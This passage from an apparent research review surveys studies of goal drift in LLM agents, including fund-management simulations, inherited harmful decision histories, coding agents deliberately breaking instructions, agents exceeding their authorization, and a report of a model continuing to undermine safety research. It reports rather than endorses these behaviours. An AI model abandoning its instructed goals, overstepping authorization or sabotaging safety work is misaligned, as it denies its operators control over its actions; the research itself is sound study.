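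Switching was harder, even with the more emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with 64 steps of profit-seeking and more than 90,000 tokens of history. In the hardest tests, though, it failed to sell a few of the wrong stocks it already held. The models consistently drifted more through inaction than through action.

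The prompt and the history stayed in the context window throughout, so these agents had not lost their instructions. Arike and colleagues tested three other explanations. To see whether the prompt had become too distant, they replaced the profit-seeking history with filler of the same length, and drift fell sharply for nearly every model. To test for imitation, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, so that an agent that copied its history would produce nonsense instead of trades. Drift rose with the number of random replies.

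The researchers also swapped histories between the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini did better when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. The results favor the explanation that models drift because they imitate earlier actions, rather than because the original goal is far back in the context. However, most of the differences between individual models were not statistically significant.

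### Inheriting a record that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an emphatic prompt, none of these models drifted under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. The original pressure test is therefore out of date. Arike and colleagues had expected this and advised against using the test to compare future models.

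Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift from its goal for 30 steps, then had a newer model continue from that history for ten more steps under the same correct prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further toward the wrong goal. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before acting, they usually recognized the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

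In a switching test with a longer inherited history, only GPT-5.1 stuck to its assigned goal. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The 2025 study found the same drift through inaction.

This is the closest laboratory match to an agent reading its own flawed notes, although a log of trades shows everything the previous agent did, while notes contain only what an agent chose to keep. The log also came from another model, so Menon and colleagues ran a further test in which each model continued its own work. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions, without announcing the change.

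Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason first, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Agents in the AI Village face a similar switch whenever they get a new goal, although the staff announce the change.

A second simulation gave a milder result. The agents managed an emergency room queue and had to put insured patients first, despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered after inheriting GPT-4o mini's record, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. But "drift" here meant putting the sickest patients first, so a high drift score doesn't always mean worse behavior.

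An inherited record can have much more influence if the prompt tells the agent to follow it. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models short scenarios in which they had supposedly already made three harmful decisions, such as buying a leaked exam and studying from it. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful next step in 100 scenarios. When the prompt included one more sentence telling them to stay consistent with their past strategy, they chose a harmful step in 91 to 98 percent of scenarios. The same sentence had little effect when the earlier decisions were harmless.

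This is partly obedience rather than drift, because the prompt now asked for more of the same behavior. Rodríguez Salgado also turned off the models' reasoning where possible. The result still matters for agents that keep notes, because harnesses often tell them to rely on those notes, as Hershey's did in the first Pokémon stream.

Even without such an instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful step in 76 percent of scenarios with the neutral prompt. The forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports Anthropic's finding that, when earlier steps had already begun to undermine safety research, Claude Mythos Preview continued doing so more often than earlier models did.

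### Drift with the goal in plain view

An agent can also abandon an instruction because it prefers something else. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and told them to favor one value over another. In one test, the instruction was to save time by not rechecking a user's login before sensitive operations, but the code contained comments in favor of security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. A second model read its output and judged that the violations were deliberate.

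When the values were reversed, GPT-5 mini mostly followed its instruction. It had also held to its goal in the fund simulation, so a model's resistance to drift in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. By contrast, in a test about personal data, Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy under pressure to make the data more useful.

An agent may keep its goal but ignore the limits on how to pursue it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen models completed at least 90 percent of their tasks but often exceeded their authorization, with drift rates of 43 to 61 percent. Llama models had drift rates below 18 percent but completed far fewer tasks. Some of this difference may arise because an agent that gets less done has fewer chances to exceed its authorization. But exceeding it was rarely necessary, since at least one run succeeded without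 doing so on 86 percent of the tasks analyzed.

Notes can have a similar effect without containing a rival goal. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored a user's general traits, such as impatience or care with money, in the agents' memory. In tasks where those traits were irrelevant, the agents then chose worse settings 38 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories. The researchers refined the scenarios to expose this weakness, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

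None of this shows that agents drift simply because they have been running for a long time. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) seems to show this, but only in 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents, although it mentions "observation windows" of up to 18 months. In those simulations, task success was 87 percent in stable systems and 51 percent in drifting ones. The paper's drift index also includes how often people have to intervene, so its finding that drifting systems need more intervention is partly true by definition.

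Outside such simple settings, it is hard to say what counts as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that agents have to adapt their smaller goals as they work, and that testers have no agreed criterion for when this becomes drift. An agent managing a fund has clearly left its goal if it buys the wrong stock, but it is less clear when an AI Village agent building a website for a fundraiser has done so.

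### Ten entries for the wrong goal

Suppose a fund agent has a prompt telling it to maximize profits. Beneath the prompt are ten entries, each recording a purchase of $1 million in low-emission stocks that earn less. The agent now has another $1 million to invest. The explanations of drift make different predictions:

| If drift comes from | The agent will probably | To test this |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the prompt | Follow the prompt, because ten entries are short | Replace the entries with filler of equal length |
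| Imitation | Buy more low-emission stocks | Change the number of entries |
| Too little reasoning about the goal | Go along with the entries unless something reminds it of the goal | Let it reason before acting |
| Preference for low emissions | Buy more low-emission stocks | Swap the goals in the prompt and the entries |
| Misunderstanding the instructions | Invest the new money for profit but keep the old stocks | State that the instructions cover the old stocks |

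Menon and colleagues score drift from the agent's whole portfolio. If it invests the new money correctly but sells nothing, it has $1 million in the right stocks and $10 million in the wrong ones:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right − wrong) ÷ total = 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 − 10) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.91

A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift. The agent scores 0.91 even though its latest decision served the right goal, so a high score does not show that the agent has forgotten or rejected the goal.

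In the published results, different models fit different rows of the table. Qwen3-235B mostly behaved as the imitation account predicts. The two versions of Sonnet 4.5 fit the reasoning account, at least when the goal changed. GPT-5-mini had misunderstood the budget, since it recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

False beliefs need a separate check because they can look like goal drift. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated fact even though the current one is in their context. If the fund agent used an old price list, it might buy low-emission stocks because it thought they were the most profitable. It would still be pursuing profit, and would stop buying them once it used the current prices.

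### One agent or a series of workers

Some people who build and study these systems treat a long run as a single agent pursuing an aim over time. Woolford and Suzuki, for example, argue that compaction disrupts an agent's knowledge of its own intentions. Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* calls agents "durable identities, not always-on processes", though mainly to explain which stored data survives a restart.

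The other approach treats a run as a series of short-lived workers, each given fresh instructions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares a run to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* describes the resulting design, in which one agent sets up the project and another writes the code.

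The two views overlap. Woolford and Suzuki also compare an agent after compaction to an observer who has to work out someone's plan from what they said and did. A new engineer reading a colleague's handover notes does much the same.

Most of the evidence so far fits both views, because the harness usually repeats the goal. A better test would remove the goal from the prompt and keep the notes. If the agent kept pursuing the same goal, and found another method when the first failed, this would favor the single-agent view. If it waited for instructions or took up something unrelated, it would look more like a worker who had not been told what to do.

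Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that later agents sometimes acted on a goal that appeared only in notes they had inherited. An agent could do this without having a lasting aim, just as a worker follows a handover note, so researchers would also need to vary who the agent thinks wrote the notes. An agent with a lasting aim should resume its own unfinished plan more readily than an identical plan labeled as a stranger's, while an agent that only follows notes should be equally likely to resume either.

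In the reverse test, researchers keep the goal and remove the notes. If the agent then chooses the same direction and gets equally far, fresh instructions are enough to explain its persistence. In Pokémon, researchers would also have to reset the saved game.

Menon and colleagues changed the goal but kept the record, with mixed results. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. The standard version of Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one, which could be called persistence or drift, depending on which instruction one thinks should count. It may also not have detected that the prompt had changed.

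Deleting a goal from the prompt may not remove it completely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) argues that agents can recover much of what compaction discards by rereading their own files, and those files might also contain the goal. But according to *Governance Decay* (2026), rules that appear only in the conversation can vanish without anyone noticing, and they are safer in system messages that the harness always preserves.

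In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that started with no assigned task chose its own. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded finishing it, or had saved the result without noting what the task was. The agent seems to have acted like a new worker with incomplete handover notes, although a forgetful person might do the same.

The wording of the prompt can also influence the result. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gave agents a lasting memory and no task, but told them that each final response was "a private note to yourself in the next cycle". An agent that treats the notes as its own may only be following the prompt. To find out, researchers would have to run the same test with a prompt that describes the notes as a message from the previous worker.
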